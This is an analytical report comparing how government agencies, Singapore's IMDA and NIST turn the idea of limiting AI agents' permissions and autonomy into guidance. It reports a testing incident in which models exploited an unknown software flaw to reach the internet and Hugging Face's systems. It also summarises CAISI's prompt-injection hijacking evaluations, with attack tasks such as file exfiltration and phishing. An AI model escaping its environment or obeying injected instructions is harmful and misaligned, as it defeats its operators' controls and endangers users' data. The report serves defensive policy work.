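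The agencies never use "excessive agency" or "least agency", but they do use "privilege compromise", the name of a threat in OWASP's guide to agents. They attribute it to causes similar to those in the guide, such as misconfiguration and roles that an agent inherits unintentionally. In the guide, the term mostly refers to rights that an agent gains while running. The agencies use it for any excess rights, including those an agent has from installation, which OWASP's ranked list calls excessive permissions. They seem to have taken the term from the guide and much of its meaning from the ranked list or the general principle of least privilege.

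OWASP separates surplus tools, surplus permissions and surplus autonomy. The agencies gave surplus permissions their own group but scattered the other two across the remaining groups and the recommendations. A developer could follow every heading and never check whether a tool includes functions that the job doesn't need, which is OWASP's simplest question.

The agencies also criticise their source, writing that frameworks such as OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE ATLAS focus on the weaknesses of language models, so "some attack vectors unique to agentic AI may not be fully captured." OWASP had already tried to fill this gap with a newer list for agents, which the agencies include in their further reading but don't mention in the criticism.

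### Firm words without a duty

The May guidance is worded mostly as advice, though parts of it sound like legal requirements. Most of the individual controls are imperatives under the heading "Recommended best practices", and in the introduction the agencies use "strongly recommend" and "should". In their conclusion, however, they call strong governance, explicit accountability, rigorous monitoring and human oversight "not optional safeguards but essential prerequisites".

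The guidance is advisory. In the disclaimer, the agencies describe the material as general, tell readers not to treat it as legal advice, and accept no liability for loss that results from relying on it. They name no inspector or penalty. An organisation that gives its agent unrestricted access to the finance system ignores good advice from five governments' experts, but it breaks no rule unless a contract or law forbids this.

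The agencies don't define "low-risk", and they leave each organisation to classify its agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. But they do tell organisations to limit permissions to what "approved tasks" require and to compare an agent's active objectives with an approved baseline. To do this properly, an organisation would have to write down what each agent is for. An auditor could then check the agent's permissions against that description.

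### Too cautious, or too general?

The introduction to the guidance states that "organisations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks." Read literally, this rules out most of the agents that the guidance goes on to discuss. Its scenarios include an agent that approves payments and another that installs security patches on every company device, and neither task is low-risk. The guidance also recommends human approval for agents' high-impact actions, which is odd if agents should only be given low-risk tasks.

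The agencies partly explain this. They write that oversight should ensure that agents approved for low-risk work "cannot autonomously progress into higher-risk activities", which makes the approval step a backup safeguard. That doesn't account for the advice to increase access and autonomy in phases. Their conclusion also tells organisations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with" low-risk tasks, which is much more permissive than "only".

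The agencies' case for caution is reasonable. They say that methods for evaluating agents are immature, are sensitive to small changes of wording and capture real conditions only in part, which can make reliable validation nearly impossible. If nobody can show that an agent is safe for sensitive work, the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to use it there. Until methods and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. But this advice gives little help to an organisation that has already decided to go further than it recommends, and the agencies observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

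The complaint that the guidance is too general is more justified. The guidance contains more than a hundred recommended practices, most of them a line long. An appendix sets out prerequisites, but otherwise the agencies don't rank the practices or indicate which ones a small firm could skip. The same list includes restricting what a login can access, which takes an afternoon, and building a system in which every agent proves cryptographically that it is running unmodified code, which takes a specialist team.

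Some of the practices also conflict. The agencies warn that every component widens the attack surface, but they recommend adding a second agent to check new tasks against policy and redundant agents to check each other's output. Each added agent may be worth the risk, but the guidance doesn't help readers decide when it is.

The general wording is defensible, because the agencies were writing for every kind of organisation in five countries. They also want agents brought under existing security frameworks, where an organisation may already have its own definition of high impact. ANSSI also wrote for a broad audience in 2024 and warned that it couldn't guarantee its recommendations would suit every system, but it still named bank transfers and firewall changes.

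### An escape during testing

The May text assumes that once someone has set an agent's limits, the surrounding software will enforce them. An incident that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described on 24 July casts doubt on that assumption. OpenAI was testing a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, on a benchmark of maximum hacking ability, and had deliberately switched off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity. While looking for the benchmark's solution, the models found and exploited an unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted internally. They then reached the internet and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share models and data.

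Nobody had granted the models that access. Withholding a permission stops an agent only if the agent can't find a flaw in the software that checks permissions. An ordinary office agent probably won't find one. Narrow permissions are still worth having for an agent that is good at finding flaws, but they can't be the only barrier.

ASD's recommendations reflect this in part. ASD repeats the May advice on minimum permissions, human approval of high-impact or sensitive actions, logging and the vetting of outside tools. It also asks organisations to isolate agents, apply overlapping layers of control, have a way to halt an agent mid-task and set explicit limits on autonomous planning and execution.

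The July text is also more favourable to agents. ASD says that they could become "a powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders" and encourages organisations to keep adopting AI. It advises them to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". This advice omits the "only" that appeared in the May guidance. ASD doesn't present the change as a correction or an answer to critics, and it refers readers back to the May guidance. But an organisation that wants to move an agent on to more sensitive work can find support in the July text that it can't find in the May introduction.

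The same month, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published its own web edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified on 10 September. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses* announces another Australian publication, on how the harness, the ordinary software around a model that runs its tool calls, affects security and governance. This focus is sensible because the harness is the part of an agent where a developer can enforce a limit without relying on the model.

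### Agents on the attacking side

In autumn 2026 the agencies had to deal with both organisations' own agents going wrong and other people's agents breaking in. On the first problem, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reported on 20 October that NIST, CISA and the NSA had issued ten voluntary practices for incidents involving rogue AI agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They are for organisations whose agents have already gone out of bounds, whereas most of the earlier advice aimed to prevent that.

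The second problem led CISA to publish an alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), on 30 November. It did so after responding to numerous incidents at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. These frameworks are attack tools in which language models drive agents that automate stages of an intrusion. CISA calls the agents "super intelligence (SI) agents" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

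According to CISA, AI tools let attackers work faster and against more organisations, but don't change their techniques or the weaknesses they target. It therefore recommends familiar defences: fewer systems exposed to the internet, prompt patching, login methods that resist phishing, and least privilege. To apply least privilege, it advises organisations to verify that "accounts, roles, and processes operate with the minimum permissions necessary".

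That sentence could have come from NIST's 2005 catalogue. The agencies included a similar sentence in the May guidance to limit what an organisation's own agent could do, whereas CISA used this one in November to limit how far an intruder's agent could get after taking over an account. The November advice also applies to an organisation's own agents, since each runs under an account that an intruder could steal, but the alert isn't evidence that CISA had taken up the idea of excessive agency.

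The alert uses the word "urges", and private companies are free to ignore its advice. For patching, CISA also points to its Binding Operational Directive 26-04. Such directives are mandatory for federal civilian agencies, so those agencies must prioritise certain updates.

Other agencies responded similarly. Zurier (2026) reports in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* that the FBI's director publicised Countershift, a six-step approach to resilience and faster reporting, on 1 December. Britain's NCSC made the same point as CISA in the title of its advice on these attacks, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*.

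Faster attacks make the May restriction harder to follow. An agent that patches servers or isolates an infected machine needs broad access to sensitive systems, and the six agencies want a person to approve some actions, including system resets, while attackers' agents don't wait for approval. Larry Maccherone's complaint about OWASP's list, that limiting an AI system's agency limits its ability to repair security gaps, is stronger here than it was against read-only logins. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* says that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers but can still do much with it. One workable compromise is to let a defensive agent take steps that are easy to undo, such as disconnecting one laptop from the network, and to require a person's approval for the rest. The May guidance leaves room for this by asking organisations to classify actions by reversibility,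 although its introduction would rule out using an agent for this work at all.

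## Singapore's framework for agentic AI

Singapore published guidance on agents a little over three months before the six agencies did, and made limits on tools and autonomy a separate step instead of scattering them through a long list. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, launched the framework in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to her ministry's press release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The framework's author is the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency that regulates telecoms and media and promotes the digital industry.

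IMDA published version 1.5, the current edition of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, on 20 May 2026 and made slight changes on 5 June. The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. IMDA asks them to assess and bound the risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help users to use agents responsibly. Most of what OWASP calls excessive agency falls under assessing and bounding the risks.

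### What an agent can do and what it decides

IMDA separates two properties that are easy to run together when calling an agent powerful. Action-space is the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide for itself how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent can have a lot of one and little of the other, as in IMDA's example of a software engineering agent:

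| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Lists file directories but needs approval to read a file; cannot write files or use the web | Browses the web and reads and changes files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot write files or reach outside systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys features on its own |

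Separating an agent's action-space from its autonomy is useful because developers limit them in different ways. They shrink the action-space by removing a tool or making a login read-only, and reduce autonomy by requiring approval or setting the order of the agent's steps in advance.

However, the number of tools an agent has is a poor measure of its action-space. IMDA gives the example of computer-use agents, whose main tool is a computer with a browser. Such an agent has few tools, but it can do anything a person could do by clicking and typing.

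For autonomy, IMDA describes four levels of human involvement:

- **Agent proposes, human operates.** A person reviews and approves every action.
- **Agent and human collaborate.** The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time.
- **Agent operates, human approves.** The agent mostly works alone and stops for approval when something fails or a step is critical, for instance before it deletes a database or pays out more than a limit set in advance.
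- **Agent operates, human observes.** The agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

The second and third levels differ partly by a sum of money, which IMDA leaves the deployer to set. Elsewhere, IMDA includes payments of any size in its examples of irreversible actions for which an organisation might require approval. Because these are only examples, the two passages don't directly contradict each other, but a company can't learn from them whether its agent may pay a $20 invoice without approval.

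### Ten factors and no score

IMDA advises organisations to decide whether a job suits an agent before setting limits on the agent. It treats risk as a function of impact (how bad a failure would be) and likelihood (how probable a failure is), and gives five factors for each.

| Factor | Affects | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and use | Impact | Summarises internal meetings | Executes financial transactions |
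| Sensitive data | Impact | Sees only public information | Sees customers' personal data |
| Access to external systems | Impact | Uses only internal or isolated tools | Sends data to other companies' systems |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Can only read a database | Can also write to it |
| Reversibility | Impact | Schedules meetings | Emails people outside the organisation |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step |
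| Task complexity | Likelihood | Extracts action points from a transcript | Applies a nuanced data-sharing policy |
| Exposure to external systems | Likelihood | Reads a knowledge base that trusted staff maintain | Reads the open web |
| Outside provider | Likelihood | Built in-house, fully visible | Bought from a vendor who discloses little |
| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent working through a sequence | Several agents that hand tasks to each other |

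Roughly, a larger action-space raises the impact of any harm, and more autonomy raises its likelihood. Access to external systems raises both, because an outside connection lets an attacker's instructions in and lets data out. An organisation that works through IMDA's factors should therefore notice the danger addressed by ANSSI's R27, that of an agent acting automatically on emails or web pages.

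IMDA does not weight the factors or set a score above which an agent is too risky. The factors also measure how much power an agent has, whereas excessive agency is power beyond what the job needs. A payroll agent would rate high on almost every factor even if it had only the access it needed. A meeting summariser with a forgotten delete function would rate low on most of them, despite having access it does not need. An organisation therefore needs to ask separately whether an agent has more access than its job requires, a question IMDA raises when it turns to limits.

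### Three limits against three causes

IMDA asks organisations to consider three limits on agents. The first is on access to tools and systems. An agent should get only the tools and data its task needs. A coding assistant, for example, may not need a broad web search tool if it already has up-to-date software documentation. The second is on autonomy, which the organisation should limit in tasks that follow a process by writing a standard operating procedure and constraining the agent to it. The third is on the area of impact. The organisation should be able to take a malfunctioning agent offline and contain the damage, for instance by running the agent in a self-contained environment with little network and data access.

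IMDA's first limit combines excessive functionality and excessive permissions, which OWASP lists separately. As a result, a developer might remove every unneeded tool without checking whether the remaining ones contain unneeded functions. IMDA covers this elsewhere, in its definition of action-space and its advice to limit some tools to read access, but developers have to connect these passages themselves.

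IMDA's guidance matches OWASP's less closely on autonomy. For OWASP, excessive autonomy is the lack of an independent check on high-impact actions, while IMDA's limit fixes the order of the agent's steps. An agent could follow its procedure exactly, delete a customer's account without asking anyone, and so stay within IMDA's limit while having excessive autonomy in OWASP's sense. IMDA does ask for human approval of high-stakes and irreversible actions, but it does so ten pages later, under accountability.

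On this point IMDA is closer to OWASP's later principle of least agency, which limits how much an agent decides. IMDA also notes that fixed workflows may suit some jobs better than agents, and applying least agency sometimes leads to the same conclusion.

The third limit, containment, has no counterpart among the causes OWASP gives for why an agent can do damage. It is meant for cases where something has already gone wrong. It does more than the logging and rate limits that OWASP lists as ways to reduce damage, because an isolated agent can't reach most systems.

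OWASP's mailbox assistant shows how the limits differ in practice. The first limit stops the theft by giving the assistant a read-only tool, which is also OWASP's fix. The second stops it too, provided that ordinary code fixes the sequence as fetch, summarise, display, with no sending step. The third helps much less because the stolen data leaves through the mail service, which the assistant has to reach to do its job.

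### What the footnotes credit

Version 1.5 does not use the phrases "excessive agency" or "least agency", and its footnotes on the limits cite other sources. IMDA cites an article by the consultancy PwC for minimum access to tools, and a guide by McKinsey, another consultancy, for self-contained environments. For fixed procedures, it cites Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company that built a framework for agents around them.

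IMDA credits the ideas behind the limits in separate footnotes, citing the World Economic Forum for the distinction between action-space and autonomy, and a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University for the levels of human involvement. The World Economic Forum footnote is attached to the sentence that introduces the distinction, so it is clearer evidence for the source of the idea than for the source of the term "action-space", for which IMDA gives "authority" and "capabilities" as alternatives.

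IMDA names memory poisoning, tool misuse and privilege compromise as common threats and refers readers to OWASP's guide to agent threats for the rest. The framework's reading list has four OWASP documents, among them that guide and the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, but it omits OWASP's list for language-model applications, which has the entry on excessive agency.

IMDA's framework cites OWASP and uses its distinctive terms for the threats, and these are the two strongest grades of evidence for uptake. The evidence that the limits also came from OWASP is weak. IMDA could have written all three without OWASP's list, and its footnotes suggest that it did. However, a footnote to PwC doesn't show that an idea as old as least privilege originated there, and PwC or McKinsey may have read OWASP before writing their own advice.

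Another drawback of these sources is that PwC and McKinsey sell advice on adopting AI, and PwC also supplied a case study for version 1.5. That doesn't make minimum access bad advice, but IMDA could have cited older sources with no commercial interest.

### The security addendum and GovTech's framework

IMDA also drew on two documents from other parts of Singapore's government. One is the Cyber Security Agency's addendum on agents to its 2024 guidelines for securing AI systems. CSA (2025) consulted on a draft from 22 October to 31 December 2025. The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore (AmChamSG) wrote to the agency's chief executive on 30 December, in its *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025).

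Consultation on the addendum has ended. CSA's page for it, *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), is dated 17 June 2026, although a leftover line at the top still describes a release for consultation. CSA wrote the addendum for the people responsible for a particular system. It shows them how to map an agent's workflow to find the places an attacker could exploit, and it gives controls for each stage of development. The worked examples include coding assistants, client onboarding and fraud detection.

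IMDA took its list of an agent's components and its account of the risks from the draft. It also refers readers to the draft for a fuller list of controls and for taint tracing, which follows untrusted data through a system to see what it can influence. Taint tracing would suit the mailbox assistant, since the attack begins with a stranger's email and ends at the send function. IMDA last updated its framework twelve days before the date on CSA's page, so the framework's links still lead to the draft.

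The Cyber Security Agency also worked with FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, on *Securing Agentic AI: A Discussion Paper*. They argue that conventional controls are necessary but not sufficient for agents, and that attackers already exploit agents' autonomy. This is a reason to want IMDA's third limit as well as its first.

The other document is the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework from GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services. IMDA adapted its picture of an agent's components partly from this framework, and recommends both the framework and the addendum for controls.

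GovTech has also had to limit its own agents. In October 2025 it gave its staff two coding assistants that can act as agents, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot. According to its case study in IMDA's framework, the first phase restricted the assistants to GovTech employees and lower-risk systems. GovTech also barred them from servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. During that phase, it built a way for the assistants to connect only to approved servers. The second phase will extend the assistants to other agencies and later to contractors.

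One of GovTech's changes for the second phase traded some human approvals for tighter containment. Constant approval requests were tiring the people who had to answer them, so GovTech let users run an agent in an isolated part of their computer, where it can carry out some commands without asking. This is a sensible exchange for commands whose effects stay inside the isolated area, but isolation would not contain the effects of an agent whose job is to send emails or make payments.

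### What changed between the versions

The January version already contained the main idea, which MDDI described at its release as limits on agents' autonomy and on their access to tools and data, along with checkpoints that require a person's approval. IMDA then collected feedback from more than 60 companies, and four months later version 1.5 added more guidance on how to enforce the limits.

Version 1.5 names least privilege in the first limit itself. Its section on identity adds that an agent's authorisations should generally be limited in scope, bound to a period or session, and non-transferable. It also says that people should not be able to give an agent more rights than they have themselves. The advice against transfers matters for cases like the leaked GitHub token in Sotiropoulos's slides. The six agencies had recommended time-limited credentials on 1 May, but IMDA doesn't cite the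 agencies.

IMDA concedes that the technology may not be ready for permissions that change with the task. Most authorisation systems use rights fixed in advance, which work poorly for an agent that serves several users or creates other agents to help it. A company that wants task-based permissions may have to build part of the system itself.

The new overview of controls is probably the most useful addition. IMDA prefers limits enforced by ordinary software over instructions in a prompt. If an agent shouldn't use a tool, the organisation should block the call instead of telling the model not to make it. If the agent should follow a procedure, the organisation should set the order of the steps in code. Where an organisation can only use a less reliable limit, it should add monitoring or human review. IMDA makes an exception for dangers that are hard to define by rule, such as harmful content,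 which another model may detect better.

Version 1.5 also suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's action and how quickly they respond, because a low rejection rate or very fast responses may mean that they are approving without looking. A low rate could equally mean that the agent is good at its job. An organisation could check whether reviewers are paying attention by planting a few bad requests and counting how many they catch, though IMDA doesn't propose this test. IMDA does recommend refusing an action by default when the approver is unreachable.

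The remaining changes include two of the ten risk factors (outside providers and system complexity), a section on risks from groups of agents, and advice on reviewing changes, because a small edit to one agent can disrupt others. Most of the added length appears to be case studies.

### How companies applied the limits

Dayos, which sells automation software, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. In the case study it supplied to IMDA, Dayos reports that the switch took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. Before the agent went live, Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

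| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolves the ticket with the user's confirmation; no engineer takes part |
| 2 | 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix; an engineer must approve it |
| 3 | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, permission changes | Nothing |

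This is the framework's clearest example of basing an agent's autonomy on how much harm a mistake would do. The first tier, which Dayos considers fully reversible, is the weak spot. An engineer can reset a password again or withdraw access, but an intruder who made the request may already have copied the files. The intruder's own confirmation is no safeguard, and the biweekly audit covers only a sample of the agent's actions after the fact. It is also unclear why granting an access request belongs in tier 1 when changing permissions belongs in tier 3.

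The bank OCBC set tighter limits on its agents' autonomy. Its private banking subsidiary, Bank of Singapore, uses agents to read clients' tax filings, company reports and property documents and draft memos on the source of each client's wealth. OCBC told IMDA that each agent has one narrow job, such as extracting figures or checking a draft, and starts only when a set workflow triggers it, and that people make the decisions. The case study gives much less detail on which files and systems the agents can reach, though an agent that can't make decisions could still leak a client's tax return.

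IMDA wrote the third case itself, about OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people control through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack. OpenClaw's developers launched it with few security controls. IMDA drew on the experience of GovTech, the Cyber Security Agency, Grab and Microsoft. It advises against using OpenClaw unmodified in systems that handle sensitive data or money, installing it on a main work device that holds sensitive data, or building one "all-powerful" agent instead of several narrow ones. It wants software to enforce approvals because the agent may "forget" an instruction in its prompt. It also tells organisations to try forbidden actions before launch to see whether the restrictions hold, which is about the closest the framework comes to a clear pass-or-fail test.

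A payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company, has the most exact limits. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources issues a credential that specifies which employees' records the agent may use, the caps on expense claims, and a ceiling on the total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. Terminal 3 sells this kind of technology, so its account in IMDA's framework also advertises its products. But the ceiling guards against an agent using a permitted tool for far too large an amount, which least privilege does not.

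Some of the other cases fit the framework's own advice poorly. Stability Solutions, which runs 26 agents around the clock, told IMDA that it optimised the system to have access to as much information as possible so that it can coordinate the company's teams. This is nearly the opposite of the framework's advice to keep data access to a minimum. Stability added stricter controls only for an agent that talks to outsiders, though an internal agent can also read a document containing malicious instructions.

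Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, asks for approval before it edits files and asks again in each new session. Approval to run a shell command, which is usually more dangerous, can be permanent for a project or a command. Tencent partly compensates by requiring fresh approval when a familiar command looks suspicious. IMDA presents both cases as illustrations of good practice without criticising either, so copying a case study doesn't necessarily mean following the framework.

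### "Should consider"

The framework is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* confirms, but organisations remain legally accountable under other laws for what their agents do. A bank such as OCBC also answers to the Monetary Authority of Singapore.

The wording matches this status. IMDA introduces the three limits with "organisations should consider defining limits", so a company that considers them and decides against them has still followed the guidance. In the summary, IMDA uses even weaker wording, writing that organisations "could" limit an agent's scope of impact. It words the individual limits more firmly, as in "Define least-privilege policies", but presents them in a list of things to consider.

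After setting its limits, the organisation judges for itself whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Nobody outside the organisation checks that judgement, and the framework sets no threshold for it. IMDA provides for no inspection, certificate or penalty. Under the six questions, the framework is voluntary and has a clear addressee but very few other binding features.

IMDA suggests that senior managers define each permitted use and the data an agent may access for that use, that someone record each delegation of authority, and that one central system track every agent's identity and permissions. An organisation that followed all this advice would give an auditor a record that NIST's rule on least privilege lacked. The auditor could compare the list of permissions with the list of uses and look for permissions that no use justifies.

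One of the case studies shows that outsiders can test such limits. Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, tested an internal agent at the property company City Developments Limited. Knovel used seven user accounts to check access across four business areas, and asked indirect questions about areas that an account wasn't supposed to see. For example, a user cleared only for property data might ask about a hotel's revenue. Knovel then compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received. This test works because City Developments had already decided which data each user could see.

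Parts of the framework could become binding on suppliers through their contracts with customers. IMDA advises organisations to include security and data protection terms in these contracts, and to ask suppliers for features such as narrowly scoped access keys and logs of tool calls.

### The case for a document that keeps changing

IMDA calls the framework a "living document" and invites corrections and new cases because, it says, agents are developing too fast for fixed guidance. MDDI adds that Singapore wants guardrails that leave room for innovation. IMDA also thinks that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale, which is a fair argument against a law requiring approval for everything.

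The record so far supports the argument that guidance can be revised faster than law. IMDA revised the framework within four months, and few legislatures could have amended a statute that quickly. A law passed in January would also have had to rely on identity systems that IMDA says don't yet handle agents well.

But voluntary guidance mainly reaches organisations that already want to be careful. It does not help people harmed by the agent of a careless company that never read it, such as customers whose data the agent leaks. The people at risk also seem to have had little part in writing the guidance. IMDA's acknowledgements list technology firms, banks, consultancies and government agencies, including the competition and consumer regulator, but apparently no trade union or consumers' association. Many of the companies sell agents or services for controlling them, so they have good reason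 to prefer recommendations to binding rules.

Frequent revision also makes the text harder to cite. IMDA's editions of 20 May and 5 June are both version 1.5, but only the later one includes a case study from the drug company MSD. The case study describes five levels of agency, with stricter review at each, and a rule that agents built into outside vendors' products may not act beyond those products. This addition is harmless, but a contract requiring compliance with "version 1.5" would already be ambiguous, and the next change might affect a limit on agents.

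The argument from speed is also much stronger for some parts of the framework than for others. Protocols, identity standards and methods for testing groups of agents are unsettled, and MDDI announced in January that IMDA was still developing guidelines for testing agents. The duty to record an agent's purpose, tools and rights doesn't depend on any of these, so Singapore could make that record compulsory and leave the rest as advice.

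## NIST profiles, overlays and agent standards

NIST put least privilege into its control catalogue in 2005, so it had less need than most bodies to learn the idea from OWASP. It still had to adapt the rule to software that chooses its own steps. NIST's July 2024 guidance on generative AI barely mentions agents. By February 2026 NIST was running an initiative on agents, but as of early December 2026 it had not published the security controls it plans for them.

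### Twelve risks and one mention of agents

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) is a profile, meaning that it adapts NIST's general AI framework of January 2023 to one technology, in this case generative AI. NIST lists twelve risks that the technology creates or makes worse:

1. Easier access to information or design capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
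2. Confabulation, or false content that a model presents with confidence
3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content
4. Data privacy
5. Environmental impacts
6. Harmful bias and homogenization (overly uniform output)
7. Human-AI configuration, such as people relying on a system too much
8. Information integrity, including disinformation
9. Information security, which covers both help for attackers and attacks on the AI system itself
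10. Intellectual property
11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content
12. Value chain and component integration, such as third-party parts that nobody vetted properly

Most of these concern what a model writes or draws. None is about a system that has too much power to act.

The NIST profile mentions autonomous agents once, in suggested action MS-2.7-001, which lists them between reverse engineering and model theft as a security threat. It doesn't specify whether these are an organisation's own agents or an attacker's. Elsewhere, "agents" refers only to chemical or biological agents. The profile mentions plugins in two places and doesn't use the terms "least privilege", "permissions" or "autonomy".

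A few of the suggested actions come close to a limit on agents without setting one.

| Action | What NIST suggests | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| MP-1.1-002 | Document the system's expected and acceptable context of use | The access that this use requires |
| GV-4.2-003 | Include third-party plugins when documenting the system's impacts | Any restriction on the plugins |
| MP-2.2-002 | Observe how the system interacts with external networks | Any restriction on the interaction |
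| MS-4.2-004 | Record cases where people override the system's decisions | A list of actions that need approval first |
| GV-1.7-001 and MG-2.4-004 | Make sure the system can be switched off, and set criteria for doing so | Anything that works before the damage starts |

An organisation could follow all of these and still give a mail summariser the power to send.

The gap is odd because NIST describes the attack that makes surplus access dangerous. It reports that researchers have stolen data and run malicious code by hiding prompt injections in data that an application retrieves. The profile's scope partly explains the gap. NIST's working group concentrated on governance, content provenance, testing before deployment and incident disclosure, and NIST left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. NIST also calls information security a mature field with standard practices,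 so it may have expected readers to look up access limits, which the profile doesn't include, in its control catalogue.

On a page about disclosing incidents, the profile links to OWASP's list for language-model applications. NIST warns there that content delivered through plugins often has "inconsistent or insufficient access control". The link goes to the whole list, not to the entry on excessive agency, so it shows that NIST knew of the list but is little evidence that NIST adopted the idea of excessive agency.

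### From 11% to 81%

NIST turned to agents directly in January 2025, when its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how easily an attacker could take one over. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the testers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments from researchers at ETH Zurich. The four environments represent an office workspace, a travel service, the chat application Slack and a bank, and each gives the agent a set of tools. In every scenario, the agent receives a legitimate task and then encounters data containing a malicious instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out that instruction.

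The agent ran on the October 2024 upgrade of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the best models at resisting such attacks. CAISI added new malicious tasks: downloading and running a program from an untrusted address, sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and emailing a phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. CAISI often got the agent to carry out each kind of task.

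CAISI then worked with the UK's AI Security Institute to develop new attacks against this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the workspace tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, although the testers had written them for the workspace. A buyer who relied on the 11% figure would have known how the model handled attacks that were already public, but very little about how it would handle a determined attacker.

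Repeating the attacks also raised their average success rate across five malicious tasks, from 57% on a single attempt to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, the average after 25 attempts would have been practically 100%. Some attacks must therefore have kept failing through all 25 attempts, which suggests that repetition helps an attacker much more on some tasks than on others.

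The model is now two years old, but newer ones have the same weakness. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, though each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average. CAISI also found that resistance differed sharply between models and that the more capable ones weren't always more resistant. Dziemian (2026), writing for the host, Gray Swan, explains that the contest tested whether attackers could hijack an agent without the user noticing. This matters for human approval because a reviewer who notices nothing wrong has no reason to refuse.

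CAISI's January tests measured how often the model followed an attacker's instructions. They didn't compare agents with broad and narrow permissions, so they provide more evidence that attacks succeed than that limiting permissions reduces the harm. The results still make it hard to justify relying only on the model's judgement to protect an agent. The tasks also show how much the damage depends on the agent's tools, because an attacker can't get an agent to run a malicious program if the agent has no way to run programs.

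Two months later, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, drew a similar lesson for designers. Vassilev, the lead author, is the NIST official on the expert board for OWASP's work on agents, and in a presentation listed agents among the updates to the taxonomy's part on generative AI. The taxonomy defines an agent much as OWASP does and warns that an agent's tools make prompt injection more dangerous. One of its examples, a model inside an email program that forwards messages to the attacker, is essentially OWASP's mailbox assistant.

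Because no current defence stops every such attack, Vassilev and colleagues write that designers may assume some attacks will work and build the system accordingly. One option is to use several models with different permissions. For instance, a model with no tools could read incoming mail, while another that can send mail never sees the raw text. Another option is to let a model interact with untrusted sources only through a narrow, well-defined interface. Both options restrict what a hijacked model can reach, as OWASP's fixes for functions and permissions do.

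The taxonomy also gives a theoretical reason for such limits. It cites a finding that if a model has any probability of undesired behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Testing can make an attack harder but can't rule it out, so organisations that hand high-stakes decisions to a model may need further measures. The taxonomy doesn't prescribe those measures, and it deliberately leaves out how an organisation should decide whether to use an AI system at all.

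### Requests, concept papers and a new initiative

In December 2025 NIST issued a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, IR 8596, which applies the NIST Cybersecurity Framework to AI. An online guide, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, reports that comments closed on 30 January 2026 and that NIST would publish an initial public draft that year. Another round of comments will follow before a final version. Federal agencies have had to use the underlying framework since 2017, so they would probably be more receptive to a finished profile than they were to the generative AI profile, although it would still be advice on how to apply the framework.

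NIST's other projects of early 2026 dealt specifically with agents. On 8 January CAISI published a request for information on agent security, with answers due by 9 March. According to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), CAISI asked companies and researchers about current threats to agents, ways to reduce them, and how to measure security. Respondents included the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, and Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity had a particular interest in the subject because Amazon had sued it in November 2025, alleging that its agent failed to identify itself properly while collecting data from Amazon's systems.

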